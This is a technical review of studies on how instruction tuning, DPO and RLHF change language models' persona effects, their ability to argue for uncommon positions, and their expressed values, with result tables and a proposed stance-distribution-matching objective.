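Spectrum Suite scores combine how far an answer moved with whether it ended up in the right place. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, measured the movement alone. They gave a model two prompts that were identical except for one statement about the person, such as how much risk they accept, and recorded the probabilities of two possible answers, A and B. The persona effect is

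log[P(A)/P(B)] with the first statement − log[P(A)/P(B)] with the second statement

If changing the statement raises "stay" from 50 to 73 percent, for example, the effect is 1.

The study covered 57 attributes, from age, gender and country to sleep quality, hobbies and core values. It used 226 questions about opinions, everyday decisions and whether someone's behaviour was acceptable. It compared seven pairs of base and post-trained models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Both models in a pair received the same plain prompt with four worked examples, so differences in prompting don't confound the comparison.

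After training, the average persona effect was between 0.76 and 4.96 times as large as in the base model, depending on the pair. The effects generally kept their direction, though some attributes gained much more influence than others. In OLMo-3, instruction tuning strengthened the effect for 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and question type, but the effect of gender shrank for all three question types. Training examples that avoid gender stereotypes could have caused this, but the study did not examine the training data.

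To check whether this unevenness was more than noise, Zhou and colleagues tried to predict the trained model's persona effects on new questions from those of its base model. One method multiplied every effect by the same number, and the other used a separate multiplier for each attribute and question type. The separate multipliers had lower error in six of the seven pairs, but the difference was statistically reliable in only two, OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5. Even in OLMo-3, they reduced the typical error by only about 4 percent. The unevenness is real in at least some models, but a single multiplier captures most of what is predictable.

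Multipliers learned from one model pair were of little use for another. OLMo-3's own multipliers predicted its effects better than those from any of the other six pairs. Which attributes gain influence seems to depend on the model and how its developer trained it, so a finding that one chat model responds strongly to religion, for example, is weak evidence about how another will respond.

### Instruction tuning and DPO have different effects

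Three of the model families have public checkpoints from before and after DPO, so Zhou and colleagues could examine each step separately. They measured how much of the change in persona effects a single multiplier could explain. The table gives the remaining squared prediction error as a share of the error from assuming no change.

| | Base model to instruction tuning | Instruction tuning to DPO |
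|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | 63% | 31% |
| OLMo-3 | 97% | 27% |
| Tülu 3 | 64% | 22% |

In OLMo-3, instruction tuning mainly changed which persona attributes mattered and on which questions. Multiplying all persona effects by one number explained almost none of this change. DPO then made the effects about 1.8 times as large and mostly kept the pattern that instruction tuning had left. The two steps changed the effects by similar amounts, so the size of the change doesn't explain why DPO's was easier to predict.

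The uniform increase is rather surprising given the formula for the optimum of preference training. In that formula, training adds β times the reward gap to the log odds of "stay". If the reward doesn't depend on the persona, training adds the same amount for both personas, so the persona effect, which is the difference in log odds between the two prompts, doesn't change.

The increase must therefore come from somewhere else. Annotators may have preferred replies that fitted what the prompt revealed about the user. The preference for typical text that Zhang and colleagues describe could also explain the increase, since it multiplies all of the starting model's log odds by 1 + αβ. On its own, this preference would multiply every persona effect by the same number, which roughly fits the DPO results. The study did not test either explanation. Real training may also stop short of the optimum,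 or carry patterns learned from the preference data over to multiple-choice questions that look quite different.

### When stronger effects fit people worse

Zhou and colleagues found that the checkpoint that responds more strongly to personas is often worse at simulating survey respondents. They compared models' answers to 84 two-option questions from OpinionQA with those of real people of different ages and sexes, using the earlier seven model families plus Mistral. In all eight families, the checkpoint whose answers varied more between groups was a post-trained one. In six, it predicted the human answers less well than the checkpoint a researcher would choose by comparing models with human data. For Qwen3.5, the two were the same checkpoint, and the result for Mistral was inconclusive.

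The largest penalty was 1.41 for Qwen2.5, in a version of the test with eleven characteristics such as income, religion and party. This is large, since answering 50–50 to every two-option question would give a total loss of only 0.69. When the researchers sampled short answers from three of the families instead of reading off the probabilities of A and B, the penalty was smaller but still clear, at 0.59 for Qwen2.5, 0.22 for Llama 3.1 and 0.15 for Tülu 3.

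Overconfidence accounts for most of the penalty, as it does for Gemma and Qwen on the World Values Survey. When Zhou and colleagues divided each model's log odds by a constant chosen to fit human answers, the penalty fell to 0.005 or less in all eight families. Human answers to 32 questions were enough to set the constant. This rescaling would also shrink the exaggerated differences between groups that Grief-Albert and colleagues found.

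Rescaling can't correct a model that gets the direction of a difference between groups wrong. In 141 cases, one half of the human respondents showed a clear difference between two groups, such as people who attend religious services often and those who attend rarely. The other half showed a difference in the same direction 95 percent of the time. Base models got the direction right in 54 to 70 percent of cases and post-trained models in 57 to 70 percent, where guessing would score 50 percent. Post-training made a significant difference only in Llama 3.1, which improved from 54 to 70 percent.

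Post-training therefore did not create this weakness and usually did not fix it. Even after rescaling, the post-trained models covered only 12 to 29 percent of the distance from a 50–50 guess to a perfect match with the human distributions. Because the more responsive checkpoint was always the post-trained one, the study can't show that responsiveness itself makes a model fit people worse, but it does show that responsiveness is a poor basis for choosing a model to match human responses.

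### Positions that are harder to reach

A model that responds to personas in general can still have trouble with particular ones. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024), an early study of this problem, examined "incongruous" personas, which hold an opinion that is less common in their demographic group. An example is a political liberal who wants a much larger military. In the Pew survey the study used, 44.5 percent of those who called themselves liberal or conservative held at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

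The researchers combined 60 positions on politics, race and gender from Pew surveys with six demographic labels to create personas. Seven chat models from 2023 wrote about 105,000 statements that these personas would agree with. GPT-4 then judged whether each statement fitted the assigned position or its opposite, and agreed well with human raters (kappa of 0.81). Since GPT-4 chose between two sides, irrelevant statements would score around 50 percent.

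| Topic | Opinion common in the group | Opinion uncommon in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 82.8% | 78.1% |

When a political persona was incongruous, about a quarter of the statements did not match the stance named in the prompt. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model falls back on the opinions usually associated with the demographic label. In Tülu 2, an open model family built on Llama 2, the political gap after DPO was 24 points at 7 billion parameters and 9 points at 70 billion. In Llama 2-Chat, Meta's own assistant, the gap was about 15 points at both sizes.

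Zhou and colleagues ran a related test on newer models, using prompts that combined a country (the United States or India) with a stated preference that was either relevant or irrelevant to the question. In Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, post-training reduced the country's influence when the preference was relevant, compared with when it was irrelevant. This should help with incongruous personas, since the model gives more weight to a person's stated preference than to their country. Post-training had the opposite effect in Qwen3.5 and no clear effect in OLMo-3 and Llama 3.1. The test compared only two countries and was not designed to include opinions that are rare in either.

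Liu and colleagues also compared training methods. The instruction-tuned Tülu 2 models took the assigned side 81.1 percent of the time, and the DPO versions 87.8 percent. Llama 2-Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, did so 90.3 percent of the time. The improvement varied by position. The next table gives the results for prompts that stated a position but no demographic group.

| Position in the prompt | Instruction tuning | DPO | RLHF |
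|---|---|---|---|
| Legal same-sex marriage is very good for society | 71.6% | 74.4% | 87.0% |
| Legal same-sex marriage is very bad for society | 76.8% | 81.6% | 76.8% |
| Undocumented immigrants should have a path to citizenship | 82.0% | 88.4% | 92.2% |
| Border security and enforcement should come first | 84.0% | 88.4% | 79.8% |
| Government should give more help to people in need | 77.0% | 83.2% | 89.8% |
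| Government should give less help to people in need | 90.6% | 94.2% | 90.8% |
| The military should be much smaller | 85.4% | 92.6% | 94.2% |
| The military should be much larger | 87.2% | 90.4% | 96.0% |

On same-sex marriage, the RLHF models did 15 points better than the instruction-tuned ones when arguing in favour, and no better when arguing against. On immigration, they gained 10 points on one side and lost 4 on the other. But on the size of the military, they gained 8.8 points on both sides, so they were not generally harder to steer toward conservative positions. The imbalance was largest on issues where an argument might sound hostile to a minority. Each figure is based on at most 500 statements, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

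The DPO models gained about as much on one side of these issues as on the other, so preference training probably does not always favour liberal positions. Llama 2-Chat and Tülu 2 differed in both training data and algorithm, and the imbalance could easily come from Meta's data.

The study did not include a base model, so its results cannot show how much of the unevenness existed before post-training. The instruction-tuned models were already 14 points better at arguing for less help to people in need than for more. Pre-training or instruction tuning could have caused this gap, or the judge may recognise statements on one side more easily. The wording of a position also matters. The instruction-tuned and DPO models scored about 50 percent on the claim that women's lack of interest is *not* a reason why few of them hold top executive jobs. They may have had trouble with the negative wording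 rather than the opinion. A low score also does not show whether a model is unable to argue for a position or avoids doing so.

A model's default position barely predicted which positions it could argue for. When Liu and colleagues gave the models the original survey questions, the option a model favoured was also the side it argued for more reliably in 51.5 percent of cases. The leftward defaults found in surveys alone therefore do not show that models cannot argue for right-wing positions.

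A model can also take a persona's position without representing the range of people who hold it. The study measured how much the statements for one persona differed in meaning, counting only those on the correct side. Among the 70-billion-parameter models, the average difference was 0.54 after instruction tuning, 0.48 after DPO and 0.42 for Llama 2-Chat. GPT-3.5, which followed its instructions best, scored only 0.19. Its simulated opponents of immigration, for example, would all give much the same reasons.

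### Why the studies point in different directions

| | What the prompt supplies | Models compared | Measure | Main result for post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorensen and colleagues | A person's other answers | Base and chat | Accuracy and log loss on the next answer | Usually the same or worse |
| Zhou and colleagues | One trait | Base and post-trained | Change in log odds | From somewhat weaker to much stronger effects |
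| Liu and colleagues | The position itself | Instruction-tuned and preference-trained | Share of statements on the right side | Preference training helps |

Much of the conflict comes from differences in the task. When the prompt states that someone thinks same-sex marriage is bad for society, the model only has to follow the instruction, which is what post-training teaches. If the prompt instead contains ten of that person's answers on other subjects, the model has to infer their probable view on marriage, and strong expectations about what people usually say make this harder. A single trait falls between the two, because the model has to infer what the trait implies and can respond strongly to it but in the wrong way.

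The choice of measure matters as well. In Liu and colleagues' test, a model that writes the same correct statement 50 times gets full marks. Log loss would punish a model for that kind of certainty whenever the person's real answer was hard to predict. Percentages and log odds can also give different impressions of the same persona effect. In this invented example, one persona raises the log odds of "stay" by 1 and another lowers them by 1:

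| "Stay" with no persona | With a persona that favours "go" | With a persona that favours "stay" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27% | 73% |
| 97% | 92% | 99% |

Both models are equally steerable in log odds, but the second would still answer "stay" almost every time. Post-training can strengthen persona effects on Zhou and colleagues' measure, yet move the default so far to one side that the model still rarely gives the minority answer.

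Prompt format affects the size of persona effects in every kind of model. When Zhou and colleagues placed a trait inside a long profile, its effect in base models was 2 to 10 percent of its effect in a one-sentence persona. Rewording the prompt also changed which attributes mattered, and in all six pairs tested, multipliers fitted to the old wording predicted less well than multipliers fitted to the new wording. Results from one-line personas may therefore not hold for the long backstories that Moon and colleagues use.

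These differences affect which model a researcher should use. A chat model told which side to take is the natural choice for writing the best case for turning down the job. Sorensen and colleagues recommend a base model for estimating how likely a particular person is to turn it down, but developers of many commercial systems do not release their base models. If the chat model's answer probabilities are available, Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that a researcher could use a few dozen questions with known human answers to correct most of its overconfidence, though not its mistakes about which groups are more likely to stay.

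## Experiments that train a model toward one side of a value

A released assistant differs from its base model in many ways at once, so comparing the two can't show which part of the training made a position harder to reach. Dierking and colleagues instead trained models themselves toward one side of a disagreement about values, saved copies along the way and tested whether each copy could still take the other side. The models' default position shifted quickly and almost completely. The models also became much harder to steer, though how much harder depends a good deal on whether they picked an option or answered in their own words.

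### Six dimensions and twelve training runs

The questions come from *CDEval* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark about everyday decisions. GPT-4 wrote its 2,953 questions, and the researchers checked them by hand. Each question offers two actions, one for each end of a dimension from Geert Hofstede's research on how national cultures differ.

| Dimension | Example of the low end | Example of the high end |
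|---|---|---|
| Power distance | Debate the point with a team leader | Defer to the leader's experience |
| Individualism | Assess a class on what it achieves together | Assess each student separately |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Leave travel plans open | Fix the itinerary in advance |
| Achievement (originally "masculinity") | Value relationships and work-life balance | Value status and earning power |
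| Long-term orientation | Prefer immediate perks and recognition | Prefer lasting job satisfaction |
| Indulgence | Keep recreation under control | Welcome recreation for the joy it brings |

Neither action is the correct one, so the questions are suitable for studying values, but they are a narrow sample. Hofstede's dimensions describe differences between countries, and Dierking and colleagues treat them only as six families of choices.

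The researchers applied SFT to Llama-3.1, Gemma-4 and GPT-4.1 mini, RLHF to Llama-3.1, and DPO to GPT-4.1 mini. For each pairing of model and method, they did twelve runs, one toward each end of each dimension. Each run made three passes over 219 to 254 questions. The researchers held out all questions about work and family, plus a third of the rest, to test the models on unfamiliar topics.

The paper calls its starting models "base models", a term that usually means models that have only been pretrained. GPT-4.1 mini was already a finished assistant when OpenAI offered it for fine-tuning. The paper does not specify whether its Llama and Gemma checkpoints had been instruction-tuned. It used chat templates, and the Llama checkpoint could take either side on request for 88 percent of questions before any further training, which suggests instruction tuning but doesn't confirm it. Since at least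 one starting model was already post-trained, the experiments show what one-sided training adds to the starting models, not how a base model becomes an assistant.

### One question under three prompts

One question is how the model would handle a disagreement with a team leader at work. The first option is to conform, because leaders have more experience and wisdom. The second is to argue the point, because every team member's perspective is valuable. Suppose the model has been trained to favour deference to leaders.

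The default prompt tells the model to answer from its usual perspective, without assuming a nationality or life story. After this training, the expected answer is "conform".

The steering prompt adds a decision principle that describes one end of the dimension, such as equal standing and a willingness to question authority. It instructs the model to always follow this principle, even when the model would otherwise recommend something else. With this prompt, a steerable model answers "argue the point".

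The recognition prompt gives the same kind of principle but asks only which of the two options matches it better, and states that the question is not about the model's own preference. The answer should again be "argue the point".

A question counts as steerable only if the model follows the principle in both directions, so it must also answer "conform" when the principle favours deference. The recognition test also requires correct answers in both directions. Random guessing would score about 25 percent on either test, while a model that gives the trained answer regardless of the principle would score zero. A score well below 25 percent is a sign of a systematic bias toward one answer. All three tests compare the probabilities of the letters A and B.

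### Supervised fine-tuning

The table gives the averages for Llama-3.1 on questions it had not seen in training.

| | Before training | After three passes |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% |
| Steerable toward both sides | 88% | 0.9% |
| Recognises both sides | 76% | 11% |

The starting default is 50 percent only because the average includes a run toward each end of every dimension. The model had clear preferences on five of the six dimensions. It leaned toward equality, cooperation, long-term planning and indulgence, as did most of the 17 chat models that Wang and colleagues had tested. Steerability fell faster in runs that trained against the model's initial preference, but by the end it had collapsed in all twelve runs.

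Fewer than 260 questions were enough to change the model's default on multiple-choice questions. Each update used one question, and steerability had already fallen to 27 percent after 48 updates. Wang and colleagues had speculated that significantly shifting a model's cultural leanings might take texts explicitly about the culture, and possibly a great many of them.

On work and family, the two topics missing from training, the model chose the trained side 99 percent of the time and was steerable on 1 percent of questions, so it had not merely memorised answers. Its answer about the team leader, for example, changed even though its training included no workplace questions.

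The training objective was harsher than ordinary instruction tuning. For Llama and Gemma, the loss compared the two options directly:

−log σ( ℓ(trained side) − ℓ(other side) )

where ℓ is the log probability of the whole option sentence. This is the DPO loss with its coefficient set to 1 and the starting model's probabilities left out. It rewards the model for making the opposing answer less likely, whereas an ordinary instruction-tuning example contains only the answer to give. However, OpenAI's service trained GPT-4.1 mini with the ordinary token-by-token loss, and that model also lost steerability in multiple choice, so the effect does not depend on this version of the loss.

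The two-option loss also creates a measurement problem. It depends only on the gap in probability between the two sentences, so both can become less likely as long as the trained side stays ahead. The test compares the probabilities of the letters A and B, which were never answers in training. In three of the twelve final Llama models, the two letters together received almost no probability, so the test compared two tiny numbers. This doesn't explain the collapse, because steerability was no higher than 0.9 percent even in the six models that still gave the letters at least 80 percent of the probability.

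### The same training on political and religious questions

Dierking and colleagues repeated the SFT experiment with questions from Pew surveys conducted since 2019. They kept questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans had opposing majorities of more than 65 percent, and did the same for atheists and Protestants. This produced 719 political questions and 97 religious ones, and they used about half of them for training.

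| | Politics, before | Politics, after | Religion, before | Religion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained side by default | 50% | 93% | 50% | 89% |
| Steerable toward both sides | 46% | 31% | 42% | 32% |
| Recognises both sides | 13% | 33% | 14% | 19% |

As before, the 50 percent is an average over the two directions. On politics, the starting model gave the very liberal group's answer to 82 percent of the held-out questions, in line with the leftward defaults in other surveys. Training on a few hundred examples raised the average to 93 percent, so the model trained toward the conservative side must have given that side's answer at least 86 percent of the time, up from 18 percent.

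Steerability fell much less than on CDEval, partly because it was lower to begin with. An instruction to answer as a member of a survey group is also harder to follow than a stated principle. "Prefer equal standing" nearly states the answer to the question about the team leader, while "very conservative Republican" requires the model to predict what such people think about each issue. The religious results come from only 50 held-out questions, so one question changes them by two points.

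### Free-text answers

A model that always picks the same option may still be able to argue for the other one. To test this, the researchers removed the options from the held-out questions and asked the model to answer in a few sentences. A judge model, GPT-5.6-Luna, then rated each answer on a seven-point scale, where 7 means the answer fully takes the side in question, 4 means it is neutral and 1 means it takes the opposite side.

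| Llama-3.1 | Start | 48 updates | 1,314 updates | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction (7 = trained side) | 4.00 | 5.54 | 6.11 | 6.09 |
| Told to take the opposing side (7 = opposing side) | 6.28 | 5.94 | 4.89 | 5.12 |
| Steerable in multiple choice | 88% | 27% | 0.7% | 0.9% |

The default carried over to free text, although the training used only multiple-choice questions. Such carryover is not guaranteed. When Wang and colleagues removed the options from 60 CDEval questions, GPT-4 presented both sides in about five out of six answers, regardless of which side it had favored in multiple choice.

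At the end of training, the model hardly ever picked the opposing option, but it remained steerable. When told to argue for that side, it still did so on average, with a score of 5.12, well above neutral. Compliance with instructions to take the trained side stayed high, at 6.59.

Instructions moved the answers further after training than before it. Without an instruction, the final models scored 6.09 toward the trained side, which is 1.91 toward the opposing side. Telling them to take the opposing side raised this to 5.12, a move of 3.2 points. In the starting model, an instruction moved the answers from 4.00 to 6.28, or 2.3 points. The final models' answers still ended up less far toward the requested side, because they started much further from it. In Zhou and colleagues' persona effects, which measure only movement, this would show up as an increase in steerability.

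A language model reviewed 75 free-text answers sampled from each GPT-4.1 mini checkpoint, without knowing which checkpoint they came from. GPT-4.1 mini's ability to argue for the opposing side remained high for most of training and declined at the last two checkpoints.

Free text is closer to how people use assistants, so the drop from 6.28 to 5.12 is probably a better guide to what a user would notice than the drop from 88 percent to 0.9 percent. The loss still matters, because someone who asks this model for the case against deferring to a boss would often get a weak one.

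### RLHF at different strengths

In the RLHF runs, Dierking and colleagues trained a reward model for each side of each dimension and then varied β. A larger β constrains the model less to stay close to the starting model. These are the results for Llama-3.1 when all the annotators favoured the same side.

| β | Trained side by default | Probability on the letters A and B | Usable free-text answers |
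|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52% | 0.41 | 93% |
| 10 | 57% | 0.13 | 69% |
| 20 | 69% | 0.20 | 82% |
| 50 | 90% | 0.41 | 86% |
| 100 | 91% | 0.36 | 91% |
| 200 | 96% | 0.29 | 87% |
| 500 | 86% | 0.41 | 66% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 0.41 | 67% |

The default generally follows β, as the formula for the optimum predicts. The dip at β = 500 could easily be chance, since each setting was run only once. Below β = 50, the reward was often too weak to overcome what the model already preferred. At β = 10, for instance, both runs on power distance ended up favouring equality, including the one whose reward favoured hierarchy.

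Setting β = 5 had little effect because the reward gaps were small. In the theoretical example, where the same value turned a 75 percent majority into 99.6 percent, the gap was 1.10. The actual reward models were trained for only six or seven optimisation steps, and their median gaps were between 0.08 and 0.50 even with unanimous labels. A gap of 0.3 multiplies the odds by 4.5 at β = 5 and by over three million at β = 50.

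The researchers also tried adding disagreement to the preference data by reversing the label on a random 25 or 45 percent of the training questions.

| Annotators for and against the trained side | Trained side by default, β = 5 | Trained side by default, β = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | 52% | 92% |
| 75/25 | 58% | 93% |
| 55/45 | 47% | 70% |

Randomly reversing a quarter of the labels made no difference. Reward models trained on those labels still preferred the majority's side on at least 83 percent of questions, including questions on new topics. Because each question had a single label and the reversals were random, the only general rule a model could learn would be to prefer the majority's side, with the reversed labels treated as noise. A real minority might disagree more consistently, perhaps only on questions about family, and a reward model could learn that pattern. The experiment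 is therefore a good model of scattered disagreement but not of an organised minority view.

With a 55–45 split, the default stopped at 70 percent, although a large enough β should turn any consistent majority into near-certainty. The reward models' preferences explain most of this gap. On average, the twelve reward models preferred the majority's side on about two thirds of the held-out questions and the minority's side on the rest. If the language model simply adopted the reward model's preference on each question, its default would be close to 70 percent. The side it took would then vary from question to question, but a user who asked the same question repeatedly might get the same side every time.

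### Training length and β can have different effects

On multiple-choice questions, steerability fell during training at every β, and it fell faster when β was larger. This supports the simple explanation that more training pressure reduces steerability, but the free-text answers suggest a more complicated relationship.

By that measure, the default still rose with β, from 4.42 at β = 5 to 5.50 at β = 50 and 6.16 at β = 1,000. Steerability, averaged over instructions toward both sides, was about 6 in every run after 48 updates, close to its starting level. By the end it had fallen in every run, often most at the lower values of β. The model with β = 10 scored 4.31, while the model with β = 1,000 scored 5.38. A model that ignored its instructions would average 4, so the β = 10 model had nearly stopped following them, even though its default had barely moved toward the trained side.

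A plausible explanation is how the researchers applied the KL penalty. In ordinary RLHF, the penalty covers everything the model might write, but here they computed it only from the relative probabilities of the two options. A small β kept the balance between "conform" and "argue the point" near its starting value but did not limit other changes in the model. At β = 10, the two option sentences together kept only 19 percent of the model's probability, and almost a third of its free-text answers were unusable. The optimiser may have added to the drift, because it rescales its updates and can take sizeable steps even when the training signal is weak. In that case, more training would cause more drift whatever the value of β.

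If this is right, the result is weak evidence on whether a full KL penalty protects steerability. It shows, however, that training length and β are not interchangeable measures of pressure. The RLHF figures from the letter test are also less reliable than the SFT ones, because in most settings fewer than half the runs kept at least half of their probability on the letters. At β = 50 and above, the runs that met this threshold chose the trained side 97 to 99 percent of the time.

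DPO moved GPT-4.1 mini's default almost completely to the trained side at every β from 0.5 to 20, as the theory predicts for unanimous preferences. Steerability and recognition depended strongly on β, staying above 80 percent at β = 0.5 but falling below 25 percent at β = 20.

The DPO runs at β = 0.5 are the study's best evidence that a model can have a very narrow default and remain steerable. The training data contained no steering prompts, so any loss of steerability must have spilled over from training on other prompts. Holding the model closer to the starting model seems to have prevented most of this spillover.

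### Inability, refusal and inattention

Steering can fail because the model can't identify which answer fits the requested perspective, or because it can identify that answer but doesn't give it. The recognition test is meant to distinguish these cases. If a model can match "argue the point" to the principle of equal standing but doesn't choose it when told to follow that principle, it is in effect refusing. If it fails both the recognition test and the steering test, Dierking and colleagues count the failure as an inability.

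Most steering failures occurred on questions where the model also failed the recognition test. As SFT went on, recognition and steerability fell together, and steering rarely succeeded where recognition failed. The model passed the recognition test but failed the steering test on only a small set of questions, so outright refusal accounts for little of the loss of steerability.

"Inability" may be too strong a word for the rest, though. A model that no longer understood the principles would guess, and guessing scores 25 percent. The trained Llama scored 11 percent on recognition, so on many questions it must have chosen the same option for both principles. In its free-text answers, it also argued for the opposing side when told to, so it could still work out what that side would say about a particular situation.

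The starting models' results give another reason for doubt. Llama was steerable on 88 percent of CDEval questions but passed the recognition test on only 76 percent, so on at least 12 percent it followed both principles without "recognising" the answers. On the political questions, the gap was at least 33 points, and one-sided training raised recognition from 13 to 33 percent while steerability fell. These results should not occur if the recognition test measured only understanding and steering depended on that understanding.

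A simpler explanation is that training taught the model to choose the option with a certain character whenever a prompt contains a scenario and two options. The recognition prompt has the same format, so the model would choose the same way and ignore the principle at the top. This would explain why it scored low on both multiple-choice tests but did better in free text, where there are no options to choose from.

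### Recognition tuning

To test the link more directly, Dierking and colleagues trained the final one-sided Llama models on recognition questions alone. Each question appeared twice, once with the principle for each end of the dimension, and the models were trained to choose the option that matched the principle shown.

| | Before recognition tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises both sides | 11% | 94% |
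| Steerable toward both sides | 0.9% | 95% |
| Trained side by default | 100% | 90% |

Recognition and steerability both passed 90 percent after a small number of updates. The default mostly stayed on the side favoured by the earlier training, for at least 92 percent of questions in ten of the twelve runs. The main exception was the run that had favoured short-term orientation, where the share fell to 35 percent. In free text, compliance with instructions rose to 6.63 in both directions, from 6.28 in the starting model. Steerability rose to 66 percent on the political questions and 78 percent on the religious ones, again with little change in the default.

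These repaired models had some damage. In one run, only 21 percent of the free-text answers were usable, and seven of the twelve models put less than a fifth of their probability on the letters A and B. The five models that still put at least half on those letters had an average steerability of 95 percent, so the recovery was not an artefact of the letter test.

The quick recovery is strong evidence that one-sided SFT had not erased the opposing perspective. Each run used only a few hundred questions, far less data than Sorensen and colleagues used to restore varied answers in chat models, so the training is less likely to have taught the skill from scratch.

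These results don't show that losing recognition caused the loss of steerability. The recognition and steering prompts are worded alike, and both require the model to read a principle and pick the option that fits it. As Dierking and colleagues acknowledge, training on one would probably improve the other even if neither ability depended on the other. A useful control would train the collapsed models to follow an unrelated instruction about the same options, such as choosing the one that mentions other people. If that also restored steerability, the models would have relearned to pay attention to the prompt, and recognizing values would have played no special role.

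### How reliance on context rises and falls in ordinary instruction tuning

An experiment on factual questions suggests why attention to the prompt might decline. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a prompt contradicts what a model learned in pre-training. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B on three general instruction datasets and tested each model repeatedly during training.

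Some tests used altered biographies of real people or passages about fictional world events. In another, the model had to complete a famous phrase with the wrong word, such as ending "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy". The score was the share of answers that followed the prompt. Llama 2's average score rose from about 30 percent to 60 percent early in training, then fell to around 35 percent. On the passages about world events, its score rose from 40 percent to almost 90 percent before declining.

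The peak often came well before the end of the first pass over the data, and scores on standard benchmarks, including a reading comprehension test, kept rising after it. Ordinary overfitting or forgetting therefore doesn't explain the decline. Telling the models to trust the prompt over their own knowledge didn't prevent it.

Goyal and colleagues explain the decline in reliance on the passage by dividing the training examples into two groups. Suppose a passage says that Emmy loved playing the violin, and the question is which instrument she played. The model has no stored information about Emmy, so it has to use the passage. If the passage is about Einstein, the model can answer from stored information. Early in training, examples like Emmy's have the higher loss and dominate the updates, so the model learns to use the passage. After that, most of the remaining loss comes from examples like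 Einstein's, and the model can reduce it further by relying on stored information. The researchers derived this sequence mathematically for a simplified one-layer model. Removing all examples without a passage did not stop the decline in Llama 2. This fits the explanation, because the remaining examples still include some like Einstein's, where the passage is redundant.

Dierking and colleagues' SFT data resemble an extreme version of the Einstein case. No training prompt contained a principle, so the model could bring its loss close to zero by learning a fixed preference, without reading anything that might change the answer. Steerability did not rise early in training, as one would expect if no examples rewarded attention to context. Recognition tuning then provided examples like Emmy's violin, because every scenario appeared with both principles and only the principle could determine the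 right option. On this reading, steerability fell and recovered because the usefulness of the context changed. This is only an analogy, since Goyal and colleagues studied facts, not values.

How far the one-sided experiments apply to real assistants may depend partly on the mixture of tasks developers train on. Some of these tasks, such as writing in a requested voice, can't be done without reading the prompt, but they may be rare. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found few instructions whose answer depends on supplied context in any of the three datasets it examined. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* found that models trained with context relied more on information in the prompt and less on stored knowledge than models trained without it.

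The chat models in Liu and colleagues' study usually took the side they were assigned, so released assistants clearly have not fallen to anything like 0.9 percent. Dierking and colleagues' results are better understood as showing what one-sided training does when nothing in the data works against it. A developer whose preference data consistently favour one side of an issue could cause a smaller drop of the same kind. Adding examples in which a stated perspective decides the answer might prevent this, but Goyal and colleagues found that a similar remedy, training on passages with altered facts, helped mainly on tasks similar to the added examples.

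### Stance-distribution matching

Recognition tuning restores access to other perspectives but leaves the default almost as narrow as before. For questions on which a developer wants a more varied default, Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching. The developer decides how often each stance should appear, and training maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_ref) − (1/η) × KL(p ‖ q)

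The first two terms are the standard RLHF objective. In the third, p is the share of the model's answers that take each stance, q is the developer's target, and η sets how strictly training enforces that target (smaller is stricter).

At the optimum, the share of answers taking stance s is proportional to

p_RLHF(s)^(1−α) × q(s)^α, where α = β/(β + η)

and p_RLHF is the share that ordinary RLHF would produce. The result is a compromise between that share and the target. Among the answers that take a given stance, the proportions are exactly those of ordinary RLHF, so a well-argued case for "go" still beats a poor one.

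Take the question about the job again, with 75 percent of annotators preferring "stay", an evenly divided starting model, equal rewards for all answers with the same stance and a target of 50–50. The share of "stay" would be:

| β | Ordinary RLHF | Matching with η = 1 | Matching with η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 63% | 52% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 71% | 53% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 75% | 53% |

With the extra term and η = 1, the share of "stay" never exceeds 75 percent, however large β becomes. The method doesn't guarantee the target, because a large reward gap or a large η can still leave a stance with a very small share.

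Stances can't be measured directly, so training relies on two judge models. The first rates how relevant the chosen dimension is to each question, and only the relevant questions count toward the target. The language model writes eight answers per question, and the second judge places each answer on the seven-point scale. Training keeps a running tally of roughly the last 256 ratings. An answer gets a bonus if its stance is rarer in the tally than in the target, and a penalty if it is more common.

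The tally pools all the relevant questions, so a model could meet a 50–50 target without giving balanced answers to any one of them. For example, it could always recommend deference to team leaders and always recommend that students challenge their teachers. Dierking and colleagues argue that balance across questions is the more natural goal, since what matters in deployment is the mix of perspectives across many conversations. But a pooled target would also let a model give thousands of people the same one-sided answer to a contested question.

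Two preliminary runs tested the method, both starting from an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. Each run rewarded one end of one dimension and set a target for a second dimension. Both targets weighted the two sides equally and gave no weight to neutral answers.

| | Rewarded side, probability by default | Distance from the target on the other dimension (KL) |
|---|---|---|
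| Reward for achievement, target on power distance | 43% to 97% | 0.58 to 0.24 |
| Reward for indulgence, target on individualism | 82% to 91% | 1.12 to 0.67 |

In both runs, the model learned the rewarded value and moved closer to the target on the other value. The improvement in the second run was proportionally smaller and came mainly from a drop in neutral answers, from 24 to 14 percent. Many questions about individualism also involve enjoyment, so the reward worked against the target.

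The same judge guided the training and scored the final answers, so the models may have learned its quirks along with the stances. A different judge, or human raters, would make a fairer test. The runs also did not measure whether a model trained to match a distribution remains steerable. In theory, it could produce the right mix of stances by default but fail to adopt a particular stance when a user asks for it.

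## Which stage of post-training changes expressed values

Dierking and colleagues trained their models with one method at a time, but a released assistant usually goes through several in a row: SFT, then preference training, then often reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The developers of a few open model families publish a copy of the model after each stage, and researchers who compare these copies mostly find that expressed opinions change most during SFT. Preference training can also change a model's positions a great deal, but in commonly used preference datasets the two responses in a pair rarely take different sides.

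### What saved checkpoints can separate

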